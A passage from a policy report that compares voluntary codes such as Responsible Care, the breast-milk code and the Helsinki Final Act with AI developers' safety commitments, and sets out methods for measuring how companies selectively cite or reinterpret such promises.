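The second possibility seems closer to what happened in these two programmes. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than others of their type in 1990. Future members of the Global Compact had both more concerns and more strengths than other companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this kind of adverse selection among the main challenges for self-regulation, along with members who make little effort after joining.

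Suppose the companies joining a code averaged 20 complaints a year beforehand and 24 afterwards, while the average for other companies rose from 5 to 8. The increases were 4 and 3, which suggests that the code added only one complaint a year, although comparing just the final averages, 24 and 8, would make it look very harmful. Economists call comparing the changes difference-in-differences, and Berliner and Prakash relied on this method for their main result.

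The method works only if members would have followed the same trend as non-members had they not joined. A company might join the Global Compact just as it starts buying from factories in a country with poor labour rights, because it expects criticism. Complaints against it would then have risen whether or not it joined.

Berliner and Prakash tried two further methods. In one, they compared each member with five non-members that had similar sales and profits and, in some tests, were in the same sector. The estimated effects were a third to a half smaller, but in the same direction. This matching can't account for unmeasured differences, such as a plan to expand abroad.

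For their other method, Berliner and Prakash looked for a reason to join that was unrelated to a company's own conduct. They used the number of other companies in its sector that had already joined, at home and in seven other countries, since companies often copy their peers. This method gave estimates three to five times larger than the main analysis. They say other companies' membership could plausibly affect a company's conduct only by leading it to join. But a sector-wide scandal could push many companies into the compact and also give each of them more concerns. The direction of their result is therefore more reliable than its size.

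Self-selection is less of a threat to the main finding on Responsible Care, that members didn't improve faster than nonmembers. Members started out dirtier, and dirty plants usually still have cheap improvements available. In King and Lenox's data, the worst performers tended to improve fastest, so starting out dirtier should have helped members improve faster.

### The code on breast-milk substitutes

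Health bodies and companies have disagreed about the meaning of one voluntary code for more than forty years. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, with only the United States voting against it. Campaigners had blamed companies for promoting infant formula in poor countries, where many parents had to mix it with unsafe water. The assembly adopted the code as a recommendation, so it bound nobody unless a government wrote it into law. The code was still far more specific than Responsible Care. For example, companies were not to advertise these products to the public or give mothers free samples.

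The first disagreement is about which products the code covers. Companies developed follow-on milks for babies older than six months, often with names and packaging similar to their infant formula. They argued that the code didn't cover these milks because babies of that age also eat solid food. But the code includes other milk products if companies market them as a partial replacement for breast milk. WHO recommends breastfeeding up to the age of two or beyond, so follow-on milk will often replace some breast milk. In 2016, WHO issued guidance that milks marketed for children up to the age of three count as breast-milk substitutes. The companies' reading fits the text poorly, and it let them advertise follow-on milks, which could also promote the infant formula sold under the same brand.

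The second disagreement, over which countries the code applies in, is closer. Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, long applied its own stricter marketing rules in countries with high child mortality or malnutrition and followed national law elsewhere. Companies that read the code this way can cite the article under which governments should put it into effect "as appropriate" to their own legal and social systems. Health bodies can cite another passage in the same article, which makes manufacturers responsible for following the code's principles whatever governments do. When the assembly adopted the code, it also called it a minimum requirement and made no exception for rich countries. Health bodies have the better reading here too, although the companies at least stated a rule that others could check.

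Monitoring has repeatedly found breaches of the 1981 international code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. For a 1998 study in the *BMJ*, Anna Taylor had interviewers question randomly chosen mothers and pregnant women at health facilities in Bangkok, Dhaka, Durban and Warsaw. About a quarter of the mothers in Bangkok said they had received free samples, compared with hardly any in Dhaka. The study relied on people's memories and covered one city in each country. It shows that companies broke the code, but it had no figures from before 1981, so it can't show whether they would have behaved worse without the code.

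Campaigners could use the code because free samples and advertisements are easy to recognise and count. They organised boycotts, published lists of violations and pressed governments to legislate. More than 140 countries have now put at least part of the code into law, though many of these laws leave out some provisions. Companies that ignore the code in those countries may face penalties as well as bad publicity.

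### Which development goals do governments put first?

Governments also choose among their promises. In 2015, UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on subjects from poverty to ocean life, and described them as "integrated and indivisible". In *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, Forestier and Kim (2020) examined which goals 19 countries with varying income levels prioritised in their Voluntary National Reviews, the progress reports that governments write for the UN. Goal 1, on ending poverty, and Goal 8, on economic growth, were by far the most widely prioritised.

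The pattern held for rich and poor countries, according to GlobalGoals' *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), a summary from the research project behind the paper. In Bhutan and Vietnam, which Forestier and Kim studied more closely, the favoured goals matched long-standing national policies. This suggests governments fitted the new goals to what they were already doing, much as AI companies cited earlier projects to show they had kept their White House commitments.

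Governments rarely leave out a goal. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* counted how many of 45 reviews addressed each goal. Goal 8 appeared in 43 and Goal 1 in 42. The least reported were Goal 14, on oceans, with 33, and Goal 12, on responsible consumption and production, with 37. Some of the countries that skipped oceans may have no coast. The committee found environmental goals among the least reported again in 2021. Most of the selectivity that Forestier and Kim found lies in emphasis, so a reader who checked only whether each goal was mentioned would miss it.

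A country can put some goals first without reading them selectively. A poor country may have good reasons to start with poverty, and governments are supposed to take national realities into account under the UN resolution that set up the reviews. Any harm may appear only when countries are considered together, because each country's choice can be sensible even if nearly all of them neglect the same goals.

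The main weakness of this evidence is that the reviews record what governments say. *Prioritisation of SDGs* (Forestier, 2019), a thesis on the same 19 countries, also looked at past policy trends and found that no single goal stood out, although infrastructure-related goals scored better than others. Stated priorities therefore differed from actual policy. For this reason, *Accelerating Progress on SDGs Requires Greater Analysis of Countries' SDG Implementation Policies* (Elder, 2025) argues that the review process should concentrate on policies and budgets.

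Each government writes its own review and decides whether to submit one. The number of reviews submitted fell from 47 in 2020 to 36 in 2024, according to Forus' *A decade of accountability*. UN DESA's *2025 VNR Synthesis Report* (2025) gives 35 for 2025. Forus, a network of civil society organisations, asks whether countries are giving the process a lower priority or lack the resources to take part.

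### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other state in Europe, 35 countries in all, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They deliberately chose not to make it a treaty. It contained ten principles for relations between states, including respect for existing borders, non-intervention in one another's internal affairs, and respect for human rights. A separate part dealt with practical matters such as letting divided families reunite.

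The Soviet government presented the Helsinki Final Act as a victory because it appeared to confirm the borders of Eastern Europe after the Second World War. When other governments raised its treatment of dissidents, it cited the principle of non-intervention. The text supported this reading only if one ignored several passages. The Final Act allowed borders to change peacefully and by agreement. It also ruled out selective reading by stating that all ten principles were of primary significance and that each should be interpreted in the light of the others.

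Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act, and citizens began to quote the human rights passages. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of violations and send it to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed elsewhere in the Soviet Union. In Czechoslovakia, dissidents based the demands in Charter 77 partly on the promises their government had made at Helsinki.

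The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in his 2001 book *The Helsinki Effect* that this second reading gave a non-binding text real force. On his account, the signatures mattered because communist governments wanted international recognition and had accepted human rights commitments as part of getting it. Dissidents could then demand that their rulers keep their own promise, which was harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. Their reports reached Western politicians and campaigners, who pressed their own governments to raise the violations. The Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings, beginning in Belgrade in 1977, so Soviet diplomats had to answer the same complaints repeatedly. Thomas concludes that this pressure contributed to the collapse of communist rule in 1989.

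The Final Act's influence on dissidents is plain, because they named their groups after it and quoted it in their reports. Its influence on the events of 1989 is much harder to separate from economic failure, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the long history of opposition in countries such as Poland. Nobody can compare the Soviet bloc with a similar one that didn't sign the Final Act, because none existed.

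The Final Act also failed to protect the people who used it. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by internal exile. By 1982, the authorities had imprisoned or driven out so many members of the Moscow group that the remaining few disbanded it. If the Final Act had an effect, it took more than a decade, and the people who relied on it suffered greatly.

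The dissidents were selective too, in that they concentrated on human rights and said much less about borders. This was fair because their complaints were about human rights, and they didn't need to deny that the other principles applied. The Soviet government, by contrast, used one principle to avoid answering for its conduct under another.

### Comparing the five codes

| Code | Who interpreted it | Who checked | Cost of ignoring it | Use to outsiders |
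|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each company | The company itself; outside auditors from 2005 | Very little | Limited, because it set no level of pollution |
| UN Global Compact | Each company | Nobody verified the reports | Loss of membership after years without reporting | Limited; outsiders could complain, but the UN did not publish results |
| Code on breast-milk substitutes | Companies, governments and health bodies, often in conflict | Campaigners, researchers and some governments | Boycotts and bad publicity; penalties in some countries | High, because it named specific practices |
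| Sustainable Development Goals | Each government | The government itself | Very little | Moderate; outsiders can compare the reviews |
| Helsinki Final Act | Governments and dissidents, in conflict | Citizens' groups and follow-up meetings | Diplomatic embarrassment | High, though people who used it risked prison |

The two texts in this group that outsiders used most differed greatly in precision. The breast-milk code listed specific practices, so a volunteer could record a breach. The Helsinki human rights passages were broader, but arrests and refused exit visas were clear breaches under almost any reading. In both cases, outsiders had a strong motive to collect evidence and could get it without the signatories' help.

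Responsible Care shows that available evidence isn't enough by itself to hold a company to a voluntary code. The public had unusually good data on toxic emissions, but the code set no target for reducing them, so nobody could use the data to show that a particular company had broken the code. King and Lenox could only show how members performed as a group.

Five well-known cases can't establish a general law. Scholars study Helsinki partly because of what happened in 1989, and many declarations that no movement took up have been forgotten.

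### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

Self-selection also makes it hard to judge the effect of AI commitments. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored much higher in Wang and colleagues' study than those that signed that September, but the July group included most of the leading developers, which may have had larger safety teams before signing. Nobody scored the companies beforehand, so we can't use the difference-in-differences method. For the same reason, the better grades of companies with published safety frameworks don't show that writing a framework made a company safer.

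The contrast between easy and difficult measures also applies fairly well to AI. Global Compact members added policies while their more serious problems grew, and AI developers have been more reliable at describing their models than at publishing the results of attacks on them. The accident results from Responsible Care also suggest that developers will take more care over failures that would hurt their own business, such as an outage or a model that embarrasses customers, than over harms that fall mostly on strangers.

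The research on certification is relevant to newer AI commitments that rely on outside auditors, such as the Joint Commitment of September 2026. If those auditors only confirm that a company has internal controls and a committee to oversee them, they will do roughly what the Responsible Care auditors did. Anthropic's yearly outside review is similarly limited to procedure. The chemical studies give little reason to expect such audits to change results. We can't tell from them what would happen if auditors tested the models directly or could stop a release, because the chemical auditors had no comparable role.

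Having few firms could make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox note that large companies such as DuPont lose so much from their industry's bad reputation that they have reason to act even when others don't. A handful of AI developers could also watch one another closely, as nuclear operators did. But AI developers compete intensely to release more powerful models every few months, a pressure nuclear operators didn't face. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close a plant, and voluntary AI commitments mostly lack such a regulator.

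The effects of AI commitments are also harder to study because so few companies are involved. The Seoul commitments have about 20 signatories, and few comparable developers refused to sign, so researchers can't repeat what King and Lenox did with 1,500 firms. An average may also be the wrong measure, because it can rise when nineteen developers improve their safeguards even if the twentieth releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

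AI's rapid change further weakens the comparison. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals from 1987 to 1996 because the chemicals' toxicity did not change. A safety test that challenged the best AI models two years ago may now be too easy to be informative. Responsible Care members renew their certificates every three years, and an AI developer may replace its flagship model several times in that period. If Thomas is right, Helsinki took about fourteen years to have its effect.

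Secrecy is probably the largest difference. The chemical research was possible because the law required every large plant to report its emissions in pounds, by chemical, to a public register. King and Lenox warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent register of dangerous capabilities, and some of the evidence can't safely become public. A detailed report on how a model assisted with a biological weapon might help someone make one, whereas publishing a factory's emissions doesn't help anyone else to pollute. Campaigners could find out about free samples of formula by asking mothers, but much of what an AI developer promises to do takes place on its own computers, where only its staff can see it.

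## How can selective use be measured?

Outsiders can still collect what AI developers publish and say in public, and researchers can study that record in four ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring conduct against indicators | Which parts of a promise a company has publicly shown it keeps | Unpublished work, or the reason for a gap |
| Comparing dated versions of a text | What a company changed, when, and whether it said so | A new interpretation of unchanged words |
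| Coding invocations | Which clauses a speaker cites, and what the speaker takes them to mean | Whether the speaker carries out those clauses |
| Blind coding of a disputed clause | How people with no stake in the dispute read the words | Which reading is correct |

### Scoring conduct against indicators

A scorer first has to divide the text into separate commitments, which takes more judgment than it seems to. Researchers at the University of Toronto have done this for G7 summit promises since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a statement as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future and collectively agreed. The verb often determines whether a statement counts. "Pledge" and "agree" count, "welcome" and "urge" generally don't, and "support" depends on the context.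 A pledge to import less energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two commitments, because researchers can check each measure separately.

Wang and colleagues faced similar choices when they turned the White House commitments into thirty indicators. The sentence about trust and safety teams lists five things companies will do, but the researchers made only four indicators from it. They left out "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", perhaps because it is too general. The Toronto manual, which rejects goals as broad as "peace" or "well-being", might exclude it too. The omission is defensible, but a scorer who dropped a clause after seeing which companies failed it would be reading the text selectively.

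The scorer next writes down what evidence would earn each point. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. The scorer then sets a cut-off date and gathers documents for every company. Two people score each company independently and settle their disagreements. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons and sources, so a company or critic can challenge any of them.

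The scorers refined their criteria while scoring, as disagreements revealed unclear rules. That is hard to avoid with new indicators, but a criterion written with one company's documents in mind may suit that company unusually well or badly. A team can reduce this risk by practising on two or three companies, finalising the criteria, and then scoring every company from scratch.

Weighting also affects the results. Wang and colleagues weight each indicator equally in their headline average of 53.3%. Using their figures but weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the average to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. Either weighting is defensible, so a team that has already seen the rankings can choose the one that favours the company it prefers.

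The team also needs to record what each company says it has done alongside what the evidence shows, because neglecting a commitment isn't by itself selective reading. Wang and colleagues name eight signatories that had published material about their conduct under the commitments, so this comparison is possible for at least half of the sixteen.

### How far do two scorers agree?

Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers gave the same initial score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time.

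The statistic Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement the scorers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

The study doesn't report kappa, but readers can estimate it. Suppose each scorer awarded a point 53.3% of the time:

- Both award the point by chance: 0.533 × 0.533 = 0.284
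- Both withhold it by chance: 0.467 × 0.467 = 0.218
- Total chance agreement: 0.284 + 0.218 = 0.502, or 50.2%
- Kappa: (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The 53.3% comes from the final scores, which the researchers settled after discussion, so the scorers' initial rates may have been different. But if discussion changed only the 117 scores on which the two scorers had disagreed, the final scores put kappa between about 0.46 and 0.54.

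The default marks for watermarking, four points for each of eight companies, may also inflate the agreement figure. If the scorers never disagreed about those 32 points, they agreed on 331 of the other 448 scores (73.9%), with a kappa of about 0.48.

Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", but a kappa of 0.51 is only "moderate" on a widely used scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Landis and Koch admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. The final scores are probably more reliable than the first ones, since the whole team discussed each disagreement. But Google's one-point lead over Microsoft is still weak evidence of a real difference. Kappa also can't reveal a mistake that both scorers share, such as relying on a criterion that doesn't match the promise.

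### Comparing dated versions

To compare versions of a commitment, a team saves each one with its collection date. It lines up the clauses and records what the company added, deleted or moved. It then judges whether each change made the promise stronger or weaker, checks whether the company announced the change, and notes any model launch close to that date.

Software can find changed words in seconds, but a person has to decide which changes matter. Anthropic's list of notable changes for October 2024, for example, left out the wider exception about competitors.

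Companies can also change a published text without notice, and outsiders can prove the change only if somebody saved the earlier version. Open Terms Archive, which records online services' terms, has collected 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. It focuses on rules for using the products, so a team studying safety frameworks may have to save its own copies.

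A company can change its practice without editing any published text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests which of more than 400 social issues a model refuses to write about. The researchers tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and report that the system can detect unannounced policy changes. A change in refusals may also be an accidental result of retraining, so it is a reason to question the company rather than proof that the change was deliberate. Outsiders can't test most promises in safety frameworks this way, because many concern security and internal use.

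Comparing versions also fails when a company reinterprets a clause without changing its wording. In February 2026, OpenAI explained that a safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, but the text of its framework stayed the same. Researchers can find such reinterpretations only by studying what companies say about their commitments.

### Coding invocations

An invocation is a statement that cites a commitment to justify, criticise or demand something. Coding means recording each statement's features in fixed categories so that a team can count and compare them. Nelson et al. (2025) distinguish the coding manual, which sets out what coders should record, from the coding form, where they record it.

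The team first chooses its sources, which might be every post on a company's policy blog, every letter the company sent to a legislature and every statement it made to three newspapers in one year. It collects all the invocations in them, including dull ones, and records which clause each one cites, how the speaker interprets it, and what prompted the statement. The team can then compare how often the company cites each clause with how often one would expect it to.

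#### A constructed count

Suppose a firm cites the White House commitments 20 times in a year, and 9 of those citations (45%) concern red-teaming. Red-teaming accounts for 3 of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators (10%), so on that baseline the firm cites it 4.5 times as often as expected (45 ÷ 10). But red-teaming is also one of the eight commitments (12.5%), and on that baseline the ratio is 3.6 (45 ÷ 12.5).

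The firm cites red-teaming disproportionately often on both baselines, but for other commitments the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Public reporting has seven indicators, so its expected share is 23.3% by indicators and 12.5% by commitments. If 4 of the firm's 20 invocations (20%) concerned public reporting, the ratio would be 0.86 by indicators and 1.6 by commitments. A critic could use this count to argue that the firm avoids public reporting, and a defender could use it to argue the opposite.

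The team therefore has to justify its baseline. Counting by commitments makes sense if the signatories thought of the text as eight promises of similar importance. If each duty matters equally, counting by indicators makes more sense, but the result depends on how the researchers happened to divide the text. It is often better to compare the firm's citations with those of other signatories. If red-teaming makes up 40% of their citations too, this firm is not unusual, though the whole industry may be avoiding other subjects.

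The questions a firm receives can also affect which commitments it mentions. If journalists asked about red-teaming nine times, the firm may have discussed it only because they asked. The team could then count only the statements in which the firm chose the subject.

Twenty statements are also a small sample. If they were a random selection from everything the firm might have said, the true share could plausibly be from 26% to 66%, giving a ratio of 2.6 to 6.6 on the indicator baseline. The real uncertainty is larger because press officers reuse text, so the statements aren't all independent choices.

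#### Testing for evenness

The team can use ratios to measure emphasis, and compare cases to find out whether a firm changes a term's meaning to suit itself. In the earlier hypothetical example, a firm counted previews as releases in the four cases where its test results were good but not in the three where they were bad. Only one of the 35 ways to choose four cases out of seven picks exactly the four good ones. If the firm's choices were unrelated to the results, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 35, or about 3%.

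That is fairly strong evidence against one firm that the team had decided in advance to examine. It is much weaker if the team checked dozens of firms and terms and reported only the most suspicious pattern, since about one comparison in 35 would produce such a pattern by chance. The team should therefore report how many comparisons it made.

### Judging a clause without knowing the company

People's existing opinion of a company may affect whether they find its interpretation of a promise strained or natural. Blind coding reduces this bias by hiding from scorers whose promise they are judging. It is more a proposal than an established method for studying AI commitments. Wang and colleagues' scorers, for example, knew which company they were judging.

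The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a good test case. A team would copy the relevant parts of OpenAI's framework, replace the names of the company and its products, and describe the model's abilities in neutral terms. It would then ask perhaps twenty people, each working separately, whether the policy requires misalignment safeguards for this model and how sure they are. Compliance staff from other industries might suit, because they read such documents for a living and may not have heard of the dispute.

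The choice of extract could decide the result. Coders who saw only the row about safeguards for High cyber capability would probably side with the Midas Project, because that row doesn't mention autonomy. Those who also saw the neighbouring column on risks might side with OpenAI. The team should include every passage either side relies on, and ideally ask both sides to approve the extract beforehand.

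The team can also test whether the company's interests affect how the coders read the text. It gives half of them a version in which the narrow reading saves the company money and the other half one in which it costs the company money. If the answers differ much, the coders' views about companies are affecting their reading. At the end, the team asks all the coders to guess the company and reports the results with and without those who guessed correctly.

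If 18 of the 20 coders rejected OpenAI's reading, that would be good evidence that the reading was strained. If they split 11 to 9, the wording would be open to interpretation, which would support OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous. Neither result would show that OpenAI had read the clause selectively, because blind coding tests only how well a reading fits the text.

### Are the existing trackers still maintained?

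Several organisations already collect or score commitments, so a team measuring selective use may be able to build on their work, though some of it is out of date.

| Tracker | What it offers | Is it maintained? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker | Letter grades for the 16 original Seoul signatories | Doubtful; best treated as a record of early 2025 |
| METR's collection | Published safety frameworks, including older versions | Yes; it includes a framework from July 2026 |
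| G7 Research Group | Scores for governments on selected summit promises | Yes; it published a full report in June 2026 |

The Midas Project (2025) launched its Seoul Tracker when safety frameworks were due that February. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. In *tylerjohnston's Shortform*, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take".

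Johnston also said that he planned to keep the tracker updated, but there is little sign that he has. In an unofficial copy of the Midas Project's home page from March 2026, the introduction to the tracker still read that the deadline "has now arrived", thirteen months after it had passed. This is weak evidence, because the group may have updated the grades without changing that sentence. Even so, anyone quoting a grade from the tracker as current would need to check it against the company's latest framework first.

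METR collects frameworks without grading them, and says that listing a document isn't an endorsement. Its collection is particularly useful for comparing versions because it includes Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4. METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic replaced its pause pledge, so it is a guide to the frameworks of that time.

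The G7 Research Group has the most experience of scoring promises, though it doesn't cover companies. Its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) examines 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at their 2025 summit in Canada. For each commitment, a member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The group also publishes an interim report halfway through the year, so readers can see whether governments acted early or late, and it will revise scores if someone sends new evidence.

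The average score was +0.61, which the group converts to 80%, but the report's table of scores shows full compliance in 106 of 160 cases, or 66%. The percentages differ because partial progress counts as half, so a government that made partial progress on every promise and finished none would score 50%. The lowest score, −1, covers both governments that did nothing and governments that did the opposite of what they had promised. A tracker of AI commitments should separate the two, because a company that ignores a promise may just be disorganized.

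The group's choice of commitments also affects the average. *G7 France*, a publication on the 2026 summit, explains that the selection reflected the range of subjects and the priorities of Canada's presidency. Two of the 20 commitments are specifically about AI, one on helping small businesses adopt it and the other on using it in energy systems, and both scored 88%. Neither concerns safety, so citing these scores as evidence that governments keep their AI safety promises would misuse them.

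Trackers often depend on a single grant or a few volunteers. A second Open Terms Archive collection began in 2023 as a university research project and passed to volunteers when the project ended. It grew to 141 documents from 48 AI services, then stopped in December 2025. Its old copies can still be useful, but it can't detect edits made since then.

### Errors that bias the results

#### Treating missing documents as inaction

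The zeros in the White House study are easy to misread in this way. A team can avoid the problem by coding "shown", "contradicted" and "no evidence found" separately and reporting a range. If a firm has 15 of 30 indicators coded "shown", 6 coded "contradicted" and 9 coded "no evidence found", its true score is between 50% and 80%.

Stelling and colleagues warn that the vague wording of safety frameworks makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments, however much they publish. When a clause is too vague to score, the team should record that and not count it as a failure.

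Asking companies to comment on their assessments before publication also helps researchers catch errors. The Good Lobby (2024) did this with the standards and other initiatives it scored against a questionnaire, and changed several scores as a result. A company's reply needs supporting evidence, but if it points to a document the researchers overlooked, they should correct the score.

#### Searching only for failures

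A campaigner who searches for a company's name and "broken promise" will find evidence of broken promises. Wang and colleagues risked the opposite bias by asking their AI search service what each company had done that might fit each indicator, which is likely to turn up favourable evidence. This mattered less in their study than it might elsewhere, because they gave a company credit for relevant steps even when it also did something contradictory.

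A more balanced search covers both what a company did and what it failed to do, using the same search terms for every company. The team should also keep a list of searches that found nothing. Without it, readers can't tell whether a company has a clean record or the team never looked.

#### Checking a statement against the wrong version

Unannounced edits to a policy can mislead researchers as well as the public. Suppose a company accurately quotes a sentence from its policy in January and deletes that sentence from the policy in March. A coder who checks the quotation in June will wrongly conclude that the company made it up.

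The list of Seoul signatories has changed over time. The summary in AGORA is based on a copy from September 2024, and the UK government added more companies to its own page in February 2025. The page's update note gives the date but not the companies' names, so a researcher needs an older copy to work out who joined when.

#### Relying on language models as coders

Language models can read thousands of statements cheaply, so it's reasonable to use them to find material. Wang and colleagues reviewed the sources their AI search service returned and made the scoring decisions themselves. Letting a model make those decisions without human checks is much riskier, particularly when what it is looking for is rare.

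If 50 of 1,000 company statements are invocations, a model might correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 950, or about 48. More than half of the statements it flagged would not be invocations, but someone who checked only its overall accuracy, about 95%, would think it was working well.

When a language model codes the statements, people should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it doesn't. The team can also swap the companies' names in some statements to see whether the model's answers change, since its training may have biased it for or against well-known firms. The team should record the exact model version, because a newer one may code the same sentence differently, and avoid relying on a single model from one of the companies being studied.

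### A protocol for a small team

Three people could run the following study in a year, with two of them coding and the third settling disagreements.

1. Choose one text and save a dated copy. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is a good choice, because the team could collect what companies say about it almost from the beginning.
2. Divide the text into duties before looking at any company's statements. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* counts four commitments in this text, but it also mentions a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The team has to decide whether that is a fifth, since the choice changes each duty's expected share from 25% to 20%.
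3. List the places to search and fix the dates. Include companies, governments and campaigners, and use the same rules for all of them.
4. Write a coding manual with examples, try it on about 40 statements, and correct the unclear rules. Leave those 40 out of the final results.
5. Publish the manual, the baseline and the planned comparisons before collecting the rest.
6. Have both coders record every invocation separately. Report raw agreement and kappa, calculated from their scores before any discussion.
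7. Compare each speaker's claims with the evidence of what it did, and its use of a term in one case with its use in others. Send the two or three closest disputes to blind coders.
8. Give everyone named in the results two weeks to reply, then publish the data along with the corrections.
9. Announce an end date, or say who will take over.

The coding form should be detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the judgment. The table shows the form completed for a real invocation, Google's reply to the British parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

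| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date, link and saved copy | Late August 2025, with the date on which the team saved it |
| Speaker and interest | Google, the company under criticism |
| What prompted it | An open letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| Exact words | The full statement, with the question it answers |
| Text and version cited | Public commitments, including the Seoul text of May 2024 |
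| Clause cited | None in particular |
| Purpose | To justify its conduct |
| Meaning given to disputed terms | None; the statement doesn't define "deployment" |
| Evidence offered | Outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model |
| Relevant matter left out | When the institute received access |
| Speaker's other uses of the term | Called the launch "experimental" in April 2025 |
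| Each coder's first judgment | Recorded separately, with how sure the coder is |
| Final judgment and reason | Added after discussion |

The entries for disputed terms and for the speaker's other uses of them matter most, because the team needs them to test whether the speaker applies the terms evenly. To run that test on Google, the team would need several comparable replies, including some about launches that went well.

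New texts will give such a team more to compare. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten more principles, the Dumfries House Principles, in late 2026. The first four also signed the Joint Commitment. When a journalist asks one of those four about outside audits, the team could record which of the two texts the company cites.

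## What makes a self-serving reading harder to sustain?

A company may keep a self-serving reading of its promise even after researchers show that it has changed the meaning. Doing so is harder if the wording is precise, someone outside the company has authority to interpret it, the company must publish dated accounts of what it is doing, or a bad reading can lead to a penalty. Voluntary AI commitments mostly lack these constraints. California's SB 53 imposes parts of all four on the largest developers.

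### Precise wording

Precise wording leaves a company fewer meanings to choose from. The White House scope clause of July 2023 left the date of the comparison and the measure of power open to argument. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

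SB 53 also defines "deploy", as the British parliamentarians asked Google to do in 2025. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Under this definition, the firm in the constructed case would have deployed its model in June, when it offered a "preview" to all its paying subscribers. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, but other clauses cover it.

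Precise definitions have weaknesses too. A developer can stop just short of 10^26 operations, and better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing power. Outsiders usually can't count the operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

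The definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exception makes sense for fifty outside testers. But a company could claim that a free "experimental" release to the whole public is mainly an evaluation, and someone would still have to decide whether that was true.

### An outside interpreter

If an outsider interprets a company's commitments, the company has to persuade someone else that its own reading is right. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have given auditors this role. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the draft required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they had followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

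The enacted law has no such duty. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could apparently report that they weren't involved at all.

The delayed start in the earlier draft is a good answer to Anthropic's argument that no well-established organisations exist to do this work. If legislators announce a duty several years ahead, auditors have a reason to train staff and develop methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Illinois already requires safety audits and that California has passed new laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

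An auditor also needs to ask more than whether a company followed its own procedure. Otherwise it will accept whatever the company means by "severe risk", much as the chemical industry's auditors accepted any management system that existed on paper and in practice. If the auditor had to publish its own interpretation of "severe", outsiders could compare it with the company's.

### Dated public disclosure

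A disclosure deadline makes a company commit to an interpretation before it knows whether that interpretation will be convenient. Under SB 53, before or when a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the law had been in force in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to argue that the launch wasn't a deployment to justify publishing its model card 22 days later.

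Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so state officials can compare them with the company's public claims but outsiders can't.

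The federal government has disclosed much less about its own rules. A presidential order of June 2026 allowed officials to classify the tests that determine which models count as a "covered frontier model", and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still didn't know in August what the thresholds were or which partners had early access to the most powerful models. Officials may have good reasons to hide tests that could help an attacker, but outsiders then can't check whether the government applies the term evenly to companies it favours and those it doesn't.

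### What SB 53 requires

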